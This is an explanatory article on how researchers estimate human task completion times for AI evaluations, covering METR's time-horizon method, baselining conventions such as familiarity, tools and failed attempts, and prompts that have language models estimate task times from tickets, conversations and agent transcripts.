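# Estimating human task completion times with AI models

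## Why human task times are needed and why they are often missing

Estimating human task completion times with AI models means using a language model, or a statistical procedure fitted to the results of AI models, to estimate how long a task would take a person when nobody has timed a person doing it. A task's human completion time is how long a specified kind of person, under specified conditions, needs to finish it to a stated standard. Researchers want this figure because it lets them compare very different tasks, such as fixing a bug and training a small classifier, by the minutes or hours each takes a software engineer. Evaluators use it to express an AI system's capability as the length of the tasks it can complete, and productivity researchers use it to work out how much time AI saves at work.

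### The time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

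The method needs a human completion time *t* for every task and a record of each AI system's successes and failures on it. METR then fits a curve to each system's record:

success probability = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at *x* = 0. When a task's time *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (*h*/*t*)^β.

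An invented example makes this easier to see. Suppose an AI system attempts five tasks many times each:

| Task | Human completion time | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a broken file path | 8 minutes | 94% |
| Convert a data file to another format | 30 minutes | 80% |
| Find the cause of an occasional crash | 2 hours | 50% |
| Speed up a slow analysis program | 8 hours | 20% |
| Build a small web application | 32 hours | 6% |

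A curve with *h* = 2 hours and β = 1 passes through every row. The 50% horizon is 2 hours, and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. Real results scatter much more than this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is therefore an average over tasks with very different success rates. It refers to how long tasks take a human, and the AI system's own running time is usually several times shorter.

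Fitting the curve assumes that *t* is correct. If every time in the middle column of the table were three times too high, the AI system's runs would be the same, but its true horizon would be 40 minutes instead of the estimated 2 hours.

### Time saved at work

The time savings factor is the estimated time without AI divided by the time spent with AI. If an analyst finishes a report in one hour with a chatbot and would have needed three hours alone, the factor is 3. The one hour can be measured, but the three hours must be estimated because the analyst never did the report alone. Any error in that estimate changes the factor proportionally, so a guess of nine hours would give a factor of 9.

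Experiments can measure how long tasks take without AI by assigning some tasks to people working without it, but this has become harder to arrange. A METR trial with data from February to June 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR came to regard the data from a larger experiment, started in August 2025, as unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably lowered the estimated speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task harder to measure.

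METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compares only two AI models, the time without AI remains unknown.

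### Ratios, bias and noise

The tasks that Kwa and colleagues used run from 1 second to 30 hours, a ratio of about 100,000 to 1. A ten-minute error matters far more for a 1-second task than for a 30-hour one, so researchers compare times by their ratio. Logarithms make this convenient by turning equal ratios into equal distances, so 1 hour and 2 hours are as far apart as 10 hours and 20 hours. The error in an estimated time is then the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true time.

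An estimate of either 20 minutes or 3 hours for a one-hour task is wrong by a factor of three. In minutes, the overestimate's error is three times as large (120 minutes against 40). On the logarithmic scale, both errors are about 1.1 in size, with opposite signs.

Bias is the average of these logarithmic errors across many tasks, and noise is their spread around that average. If three tasks take 10 minutes, 1 hour and 6 hours, estimates of 30 minutes, 3 hours and 18 hours have a bias of a factor of three and no noise. Estimates of 30 minutes, 20 minutes and 6 hours are very noisy but have no bias, because the threefold overestimate cancels the threefold underestimate. With more tasks, much of the noise cancels out, but the bias remains.

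A bias that is the same for every task multiplies every horizon by the same factor. This does not change the growth rate, but it shifts the date at which AI reaches any given horizon. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so at that pace a threefold bias shifts the date by roughly seven months. Errors of roughly this size are plausible. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change horizons by a factor of 2.3.

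### How METR times people

A timed baseline is the measured time a person took to complete a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. Code then checks whether the submitted work passes, in the same way for people and AI.

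According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), each task usually has about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which means averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to hours. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary mean is 2.5. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less, and it matches the formula, where *t* appears only as a logarithm.

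Every task in RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems within METR's suite, has a fixed rating of 8 hours rather than a measured time. METR measures how well people score in attempts of 7 to 9 hours, and an AI system has to match their average.

For the original suite, METR collected over 800 human baselines totaling 2,529 hours. On the shortest tasks, which take seconds, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 did. METR's method discards failed attempts, so it loses nearly half of the human data on the tasks that matter most for current models.

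Discarding failed attempts can make a task look shorter than it is. Imagine that four people try a task, two finish in 3 and 5 hours, and two give up after 10. The recorded time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, 3.9 hours, although half the group worked for more than twice that long without finishing. METR's choice to discard failures has some justification, since a person may fail by misreading the instructions or losing interest, and such a failure carries little information about the task's length. But ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

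### How much is missing

In the original suite, 148 of 169 tasks had human baselines, and METR's researchers estimated the times of the other 21. The share of estimates has since grown. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite (about 66) have times estimated by an expert, because timings were unobtainable or METR judged them invalid, for instance after too few successes. In that update, METR also revised the existing human times of 26 tasks.

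Most of the missing times are for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on 5, down from 6 of 14 in the older suite. If METR's count and Nguyen and Fithian's use the same definition, about a fifth of the shorter tasks lack a measured time, compared with 84% of the long ones.

Missing human times for long tasks are a problem because a horizon depends most on the tasks near it, which a system sometimes completes and sometimes fails, and strong models now have horizons among the long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks and partly because their human times are more often guessed. The interval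 does not account for error in these guesses, because METR's standard calculation resamples tasks and runs but treats every human time as exact, whether it came from four timed engineers or one person's judgment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, relies on estimates even more heavily. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its suite of self-contained hacking problems. Experts estimated the times for the rest, and AISI warns that these estimates could be too high or too low. AISI prefers the 80% horizon. It estimates that, under a fixed limit on how much text the model may process, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The suite has only six tasks of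 eight hours or more, and these have few human baselines. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, solved all six on every attempt, so the upper end of its horizon would be nearly impossible to measure with this suite even if the task times were accurate.

METR reached the same limit, and warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it then had. In November it reported results on harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has an appendix titled "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining", which suggests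 that some of the times were estimated and others measured, as in January. How much to trust the November horizons depends on the proportion of estimated to measured times among the longest tasks.

### Why nobody timed them

Cost is a major reason human task times are often missing. Collecting three successful timings on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours apiece would require 3,600 hours of skilled work, more than METR logged for its entire original suite. At the $150 an hour that METR once paid developers in its productivity research, that would cost $540,000. If half the attempts fail, as they did on METR's longer tasks, and the failures take as long as the successes, the total would be over $1 million.

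Even with funding, it is hard to find people to do the tasks. Few specialists can do a hard task in security or machine learning, and fewer still can give it a week of uninterrupted time. Becker and colleagues found developers reluctant to work without AI, and that reluctance is likely to spread to this kind of work, where a baseline for a time horizon is of little use if the person secretly had an AI model do the task.

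Another difficulty with very long tasks is that one person rarely does them alone. METR (2026) pointed out that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves collaboration. Cotra adds that long projects tend to split into pieces that several people can do at once. One could still pay a single engineer to spend six months on such a project, but it is less clear that the measured time would mean much.

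### What stands in for a measurement

The oldest substitute for a measured time is a human expert's guess. METR and AISI both use guesses, and METR sometimes uses the time a task took during quality testing. Guesses take little effort to collect, but they can distort the growth rate of the time horizon if their error varies with task length, rather than being off by the same factor on every task. Kwa and colleagues may have found an example in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Its times are annotators' guesses of how long each issue would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have underestimated the easier issues more than the harder ones. Weak models, which solve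 mostly easy issues, would then look weaker than they were, and progress would look faster.

A researcher can instead give a language model a description of the task, or a record of the finished work, and ask it to estimate how long a person would have needed. This costs almost nothing, so it can cover thousands of tasks that a panel of experts would never read. It suits studies of time savings especially well, because the work is already done and only the time it would have taken without AI is missing. METR (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts in its February progress report.

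Researchers can also infer human task times from AI results instead of guessing them. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes human timings as costly, noisy and hard to scale. Its statistical method estimates how difficult tasks are from which AI models solve them, then uses tasks with known human times to convert that difficulty into hours.

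## Deciding whose time is being estimated, and under what conditions

How long a task takes a person depends on their skill, their familiarity with the project, the tools they may use, the standard the work must meet, and how failed attempts are counted. Until these are specified, a time is ambiguous, whether it comes from a timed baseline or a language model's estimate. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR wrote that different baseline conventions could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. Some choices have a far larger effect, and familiarity alone can change a task's time more than tenfold.

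### Familiarity with the project

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees use but that neither the task description nor most outside experts can supply. For example, a maintainer who has fixed many bugs in a software package can often guess where the next one comes from. To see how much context matters, the researchers had outside contractors fix issues from one of METR's code repositories and compared the contractors' times with those of the maintainers.

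| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting step that crashes on a missing path | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Reweighting runs in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| One part of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

Kwa and colleagues put the gap at 5 to 18 times. That range comes from only four issues, and one contractor worked on a slightly different version. The contractor who took 113 minutes submitted a fix that still needed changes, so the true gap on that issue is larger.

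The extra time varies much less than the ratio. This suggests that newcomers spend a roughly fixed amount of time learning the project, here about 80 minutes. If that held for longer work, a contractor would need about 9.3 hours for a maintainer's eight-hour job, only 17% more. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* also predicts that the gap will shrink as tasks get longer.

Results from SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators assumed some familiarity with the code, fit this pattern. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues that the annotators put at under 15 minutes, and two to three hours on two issues they put at one to four hours. But longer tasks may also involve more of the project, and new hires can need weeks before they are useful, so the time spent learning the code could grow with task length.

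AI models succeeded on METR's internal issues about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. The models failed about 30 times out of 30 at adding the comments, which took a maintainer under five minutes. METR therefore advises reading its task times as the time a new hire or freelancer would take. A study of time savings usually needs a different figure, because the person who would otherwise do the work often knows the project well. On issues like these four, using a newcomer's time would make the savings factor 5 to 18 times too high.

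For short tasks, it also matters when the timing starts. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. For its shortest tasks, which take seconds, METR starts timing only after people have read the general instructions.

### Typical workers, experts and contest winners

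Even similar professionals take very different amounts of time on the same task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, so an attempt slower than 90% of the others takes about seven times as long as one faster than 90%. Some of this variation comes from luck rather than skill.

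The choice of average matters less. According to METR's note, ordinary means would be about 25% higher than the geometric means it uses. A geometric mean is closer to the time a typical person needs, but an ordinary mean is better for budgeting because slow attempts cost money too.

A "typical" completion time also depends on which population is meant. Most people would never manage to write fast code for a graphics processor, so the median person has no completion time for that task. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which takes its human times from a language model, specifies the median AI researcher. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose experiments, uses a much more demanding standard. It recruited 24 experts, paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. *TasteVal* compares scores rather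 than times, but the same choices in a timing study would produce short times because they would exclude the preparation and the slower experts.

Problems also arise if different kinds of people do the short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler warns that METR may have had stronger people on its harder tasks, but lacks the data to check. If so, the measured times for the hard tasks would be shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them, and growth in time horizons would look slower than it was.

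Hacking contests offer an extreme case. Organizers often record how long the first team took to solve each challenge, and some researchers use these first-solve times as anchors. A first-solve time is the minimum over everyone who tried, so it depends on how many people entered. METR's estimate of the spread gives a rough idea of the effect. If the logarithms of individual times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.78, the fastest of *N* independent attempts will typically take

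fastest time = typical time × e^(0.78*z*)

where *z* is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share 1 − 0.5^(1/*N*) below it. For 10 attempts, *z* is about −1.5 and the fastest takes roughly a third of the typical time. For 100 attempts it takes a seventh, and for 1,000 a twelfth. A two-hour challenge would have a first-solve time of about 40 minutes in a small contest and 10 minutes in a very large one.

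In real contests, several teammates may work on one challenge, so ten minutes on the scoreboard can mean more than ten minutes of labor. A team may also leave a challenge until late in the day, which makes it look harder than it is. A first-solve time can still help rank challenges by difficulty within one contest, but it needs to be converted before it can serve as an estimate of a professional's usual working time.

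### Tools

METR prohibited AI tools on most of its longer tasks and discarded attempts that used them. It allowed them on RE-Bench, where the time is fixed, and this may have raised the human score that AI systems have to match. *WeirdML Time Horizons* rules out AI assistance entirely and notes that people with AI help would finish sooner, which would make the same AI model's horizon look shorter.

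A definition that allows "AI tools" needs to specify what people may use AI for and which model they use. In *TasteVal*, an AI model wrote all the experts' code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. METR found in its pilot with two Claude models that the choice of model also matters. Times that include AI help will therefore go out of date unless the definition names the model. Times without AI stay comparable from year to year, though a ban on AI is harder to enforce. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, checked for forbidden AI use by taking screenshots of people's work and comparing their answers with those of AI models.

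### The standard of finished work

METR's maintainers graded the fixes to their own repository by whether they would merge them (accept them into the project). A fix scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. The 113-minute fix scored 0.25, so by the maintainers' standard the contractor had not finished the task, though a looser standard would count 113 minutes as the completion time.

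The same problem arises outside software. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which the hiring company Mercor gave four accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants. Most attempts took 30 to 180 minutes, but the average score was about 37% and the highest about 90%. If only fully correct answers counted as completions, few if any of these attempts would have a completion time.

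Pay can affect how carefully people work. METR paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other contractors, so its times come from people hurrying to pass an automatic check. Someone who expects a colleague to review the work may spend longer on testing and tidying up.

### Failed attempts

Discarding failed attempts removes slow people more often than fast ones, because slow people are more likely to run out of time or patience. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR's times therefore describe its better contractors, since the others would presumably have taken longer if they had continued. The post uses METR's data to estimate that people succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks.

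A time limit adds to the problem. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, written by someone who designed one of METR's tasks, METR mostly cut people off at eight hours. Suppose that everyone keeps working until they finish or reach that limit, and that times have the spread METR estimated. The recorded times would then be as follows:

| Typical time with no limit | Share finishing within 8 hours | Recorded time (successes only) |
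|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

An eightfold range of true times shrinks to less than threefold. METR's real data are less distorted than this, since some of its tasks have times well above eight hours, but the error would go in the same direction and be largest on the longest tasks.

One remedy is survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to handle patients who leave a study before it ends. It treats a failure after three hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than three hours. METR accepts in its note that this would lengthen its task times. But METR's pay scheme made it worthwhile for contractors to guess, or to give up and move on to an easier task. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the contractors have a 50% time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although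 METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers attribute this partly to the pay scheme.

People who give up early are also a problem for survival analysis, because its standard methods assume that when someone stops is unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. In practice, people tend to quit when a task looks long. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of game-like puzzles, members of the public spent a median of 5.9 minutes on unsuccessful attempts and 8.1 minutes on successful ones. Counting the failures as completions would have made the puzzles look easier than they were.

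### One bug, three times

Suppose a software library for handling dates returns the wrong day for users in some time zones. Each of these specifications is a reasonable reading of "how long would it take to fix?" The times are invented, but the gap between the first two is consistent with METR's measurements.

| | Maintainer | Contractor | Median developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Senior developer | Professional with five years' experience | Median professional developer |
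| Familiarity | Maintains the library | Has never seen it | Has never seen it |
| Tools | Internet, no AI | Internet, no AI | Internet, no AI |
| Standard | The reported error is gone | Hidden tests pass | A maintainer merges the fix and its new tests |
| Failed attempts | Not expected | Left out | Counted as longer than the time limit |
| Time | 10 minutes | 90 minutes | 4 hours |

The first figure suits the library's owners if they want to know what AI would save them. The second is close to METR's definition, and the third suits a company that depends on the library but has nobody who knows it. The longest time is 24 times the shortest. If the times for every task in a suite changed by that factor, an AI system's time horizon would too. At METR's recent doubling time of 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress.

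### A specification to reuse

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, evaluators should state at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must also describe what motivated people to do well and how long they actually spent on a typical question. *ABC-Bench* describes conditions like these briefly. Its baseline came from biologists with a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python. They had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished, and could not use AI.

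The specification below covers the same points for an estimated time, and users can replace the parts in brackets. It specifies the median over everyone who starts because, if more than half finish within the limit, the median can be calculated without knowing how long the slowest people would have taken.

> Estimate the median active working time for [professional Python developers with about five years' experience] who [have never seen this project]. Each person works alone at a normal pace, with [internet access and the project's documentation] and [no AI tools]. Timing starts when they open the instructions, and includes reading and testing but not breaks. The task is complete when [all tests pass and a maintainer would merge the work without changes]. Assume everyone works until they finish or reach [40 hours], and count those who do not finish as taking longer than that. If half or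 more would not finish, answer "more than [40 hours]".

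## Asking a language model for the time

A specification like the one above can go directly into a prompt. The researcher then has to decide which parts of the task to show the model, whether to have it reason before answering, whether to give it examples, and how to combine several answers into one. In its study *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a very short prompt for software tickets, which are brief written requests for a fix or a feature. The prompt contains a statement that the tasks are from open-source projects, the ticket's title and description, and a request for a number of hours without any explanation.

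### A task description

Anthropic gave this prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 1,000 tickets from JIRA, a program for tracking software work, and compared its answers with developers' own estimates. The developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tickets took, while Claude saw none of the code. A ticket that reads "dates are wrong in the weekly report" might need one changed line or a week of restructuring, and an estimator can't tell which from the text. Its best guess is something in between, which is too long for short tasks and too short for long ones, and Anthropic found this pattern in Claude's answers.

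A task description exists before anyone has done the work, so a researcher can use it to estimate times for tasks that no person or AI system has ever finished. The estimate also cannot depend on how an AI system happened to solve the task. For both reasons, descriptions are the natural input for benchmarks. *BRIDGE* compares its own method with such estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. For software issues, the two models received the repository name and the issue text. For hacking challenges, they also received the category, the tools required, the number of subtasks and a difficulty label. That label is already a human judgment of difficulty, so the accuracy of a good estimate may come as much from the label as from the model.

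### A conversation

For its main study, Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and used two prompts to have Claude estimate two times for each one. The first is how many hours a competent professional would need for the tasks the assistant did, assuming the professional has the necessary skills, all relevant context and the right tools. The second is how many minutes the user spent, including directly relevant work outside the conversation, such as running code. For the second estimate, Anthropic told Claude to consider the number and complexity of the user's messages, realistic typing speeds, and the time for reading replies, thinking up questions and reviewing the output. Claude wrote two to five sentences of reasoning before giving each number.

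Suppose a user pastes in sales figures and gets a two-page summary after four messages. Claude might answer the first prompt with 2 hours and the second with 12 minutes, which gives a time savings factor of 10. Both numbers are guesses. The second prompt mentions no timestamps, so Claude has to estimate the user's time from the text, and it cannot see what happened after the last message. If the user then spent 48 minutes checking the figures, the true factor would be 2.

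A conversation shows the scope of a task better than a description does, because it contains the finished summary as well as the request. But Anthropic's first prompt covers whatever the assistant did, whether or not the user accepted it. If the user rejected one summary and asked for another, Claude could reasonably count one summary or two. The two prompts also differ in that the imagined professional starts with all the context, whereas the real user may spend several minutes typing it into the chat, which lowers the factor.

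The model may also see only part of a conversation. Anthropic (2026) reused the two prompts, with minimal changes, on a million Claude.ai conversations and a million records from its API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. API requests aren't linked to earlier exchanges, so Claude judged each prompt and reply on its own, even when they came from the middle of a longer job. The average estimate was 1.7 hours for the API records and 3.1 hours for the conversations. Businesses may well use the API for shorter tasks, but some of the gap could come from estimating parts of long jobs separately.

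### A compressed work record

Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run programs by themselves, leave a much fuller record. Amy Deng's study for METR, *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (2026), used 5,305 transcripts that seven technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Many of these transcripts were long, so METR compressed them. GPT-4o summarized what the agent did between consecutive user messages and what resulted. A summary might say that the agent traced a bug to the cache and wrote a fix, without listing every file it opened. METR kept the code changes, since they are the best evidence of how hard the work was. The default settings in METR's published code for the method, *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline*, also cut any user message after 5,000 characters, so a long pasted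 specification would lose its end.

GPT-5 then read the compressed transcript as a judge. It estimated how long an experienced software engineer with full context would take to produce the session's net successful output, meaning the work that the user accepted and kept. METR told the judge to give zero minutes to several kinds of work:

- failed work, which the user rejected or asked the agent to redo
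- abandoned work, such as a plan for a feature that the user then decided against
- setting up and managing the agent, including writing instructions for it or finding an old session
- fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced and an experienced engineer would not have
- explaining code that the agent wrote in the same session, because engineers who write their own code do not need it explained

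For long design documents, the judge was to count the time needed to arrive at the design but not the time to write it all up. These rules all exist because, without an agent, the engineer would have gone straight to the final result. Failed attempts still affect the time savings factor, because the time with AI includes the minutes the user spent on them.

The judge has to infer success from how the user reacts. Thanks, a new request that builds on the last result, or a move to another topic without complaint counts as success. "That's wrong" or a request to revert the change counts as failure.

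### One session, counted

In this invented session, a developer works on a reporting tool. The third column gives the time an engineer would need for each piece of work, and the last column shows how METR's rules apply to it. The real judge returns only one figure for the whole session.

| Messages | Work | Engineer's time | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Sets up a helper agent to run tests | 25 min | 0 |
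| 10:06 | Plans an export to CSV files | 20 min | 0 |
| 10:14, 10:19 | Plans and builds an export to Excel instead | 90 min | 90 min |
| none | Fixes a bug that the agent introduced while building it | 15 min | 0 |
| 10:41 | Explains how the new function works | 10 min | 0 |
| 10:47, 10:58 | Speeds up a database query, but the totals are wrong and the user has it reverted | 60 min | 0 |
| 11:05, 11:12 | Renames a setting in 12 files, and the user says thanks | 20 min | 20 min |
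| | **Total** | **240 min** | **110 min** |

The session's time without AI is 110 minutes, less than half the time the engineer would need to reproduce everything the agent did. The result depends heavily on the message at 10:58. If the developer had not noticed the wrong totals and had gone on to the renaming, the faster query would count as a success under METR's rules and the figure would be 170 minutes.

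METR measured the time with AI from the timestamps instead of asking a model. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message. In the invented session, the nine messages fall into six windows, so the time with AI is 60 minutes. The windows from 10:20 to 10:40 do not count because the developer typed nothing while the agent was building the export. The factor is 110/60, or about 1.8, whereas counting everything the agent did would have given a factor of 4.

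If the developer had also been typing to a second agent in two of those windows, METR would still count each window once in the day's total. This avoids the problem that running several agents at once caused in METR's developer experiment. For a single session's time, METR splits each shared window equally between the sessions, so this session would get 50 minutes.

The windows are a rough measure. A one-word reply counts as ten minutes, while 20 minutes of silently reading a plan may count as nothing. METR reports that one staff member, who often had more than ten sessions open, averaged 11.3 hours a day with Claude Code over 26 days. Some of that time may come from windows in which this person typed a single line. The method also needs to separate typed messages from automatic ones, because Claude Code records the results of its own commands as user messages. METR checked 100 messages from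 its most advanced user that its code had labeled as typed, and found no obvious mistakes.

### What a record of finished work hides

A transcript shows what the agent produced, but a person working alone might have produced less, or nothing. In METR's most extreme case, the user typed two messages and the agent evaluated 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would take a person 785 minutes, about 13 hours. An engineer might need that long to evaluate all 23, but most engineers would probably have looked at three or four. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of finished work and classed the equivalent of 3.5 as work they would not have done without AI. Those made up about 47% of that person's estimated time without AI.

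METR's rules do not remove this kind of work, because the user asked for it and accepted it. They exclude the agent's overhead, but not completely. METR notes that people break work into smaller steps for an agent than they would for themselves, and that this is hard for the judge to separate out. The judge also sees each transcript on its own, so if a developer undoes Monday's work in a new session on Tuesday, Monday's estimate does not change.

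Epoch AI, a research organization, adapted METR's method in 2026 to avoid having to judge success. It used merged pull requests, which are changes that a project has reviewed and accepted, from the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The models were given each change's title, description and commit messages, the number of lines changed in each file, and a sample of the code spread evenly across the files. Since every change had been accepted, there were no failed attempts to subtract. But a pull request doesn't show whether code was developed elsewhere and added to the repository all at once, so the models would count such code as new work. Epoch AI searched the titles for these cases, and for changes that had been reverted and then restored, and removed six of the 7,524 pull requests.

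Giving a model more information does not always change its estimate or make it more accurate. Epoch AI took 20 pull requests that models had already reasoned about at length, and gave the models the full code change and tools for reading files. The median change in the estimates was 0%. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked AI agents how long they themselves would take to rewrite a program from scratch. Some agents saw only the task, others also saw the program's documentation, and others could try the program out. The extra information did not make the forecasts consistently more accurate, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, predicted longer times the more information it had.

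### Stating the worker and the conditions

The prompts in these studies define the worker quite differently:

| Prompt | Worker | Familiarity | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tickets | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, conversations | Competent professional | All relevant context | Not stated |
| METR, transcripts | Experienced software engineer | Full context | No coding agents, by implication |
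| Epoch AI, pull requests | One experienced engineer working alone | Already knows the code | None |
| *BRIDGE*, software issues | Experienced software engineer | Moderate | None |

METR's judge estimates roughly how long a maintainer would take, while METR's timed baselines come from newcomers, so the two kinds of figure need a correction before they can be compared. None of the five prompts specifies what to assume about people who would fail the task, or whether the answer should be a median or a mean.

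Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used 4,100 fresh sessions with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to compare how much time estimates depend on who does the task and on the exact wording of the question. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%. Fable's estimates were about four times longer for a skilled human than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. The gap was largest on long tasks. For a rewrite of LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a human, about two years of full-time work.

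Small differences in wording therefore matter much less than leaving out whose time the model should estimate, as Anthropic's ticket prompt does. Claude probably assumed a human developer, but a wrong assumption would affect the estimates for long tickets most.

Anthropic also tested different wordings on 1,800 conversations. Estimates for an "employee with appropriate skills" had a log correlation of 0.89 with estimates for a worker "competent in the relevant field", and Anthropic reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 across its variants. The wordings therefore put tasks in roughly the same order, but they may not give the same times, because the correlation would be just as high if one wording doubled every estimate. Anyone testing prompts should also report the typical ratio between the prompts' estimates, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did.

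### Reasoning, breakdowns and examples

Anthropic (2026) compared prompts with and without written reasoning for time estimates and several other ratings of the same conversations. It kept the reasoning for both time estimates, where it substantially improved the results, and dropped it for most of the other ratings. Additional reasoning may add little. When Epoch AI had its models reason much more about 20 pull requests, the median estimate changed by about 10%. Its standard prompt already had the models go through the engineer's steps, so this test doesn't show how much reasoning helps compared with none.

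The order of the answer matters too. The *BRIDGE* prompt for software issues requires separate times for investigation, implementation and testing, but the answer format puts the total first. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so unless it reasons beforehand, it chooses a total and then writes a breakdown to match.

Adding up time estimates for the steps of a task can introduce errors. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), a model lists the steps of a job task and the time each takes. The model tended to include steps that were irrelevant or belonged to other tasks. For example, a model estimating the time to write up the minutes of a meeting might include an hour for attending it. A model therefore removes such steps in a second stage. Steps can also overlap, as when an engineer comes to understand the code while fixing it. Epoch AI has its models go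 through the steps but tells them to give one estimate for the whole change instead of adding up the times.

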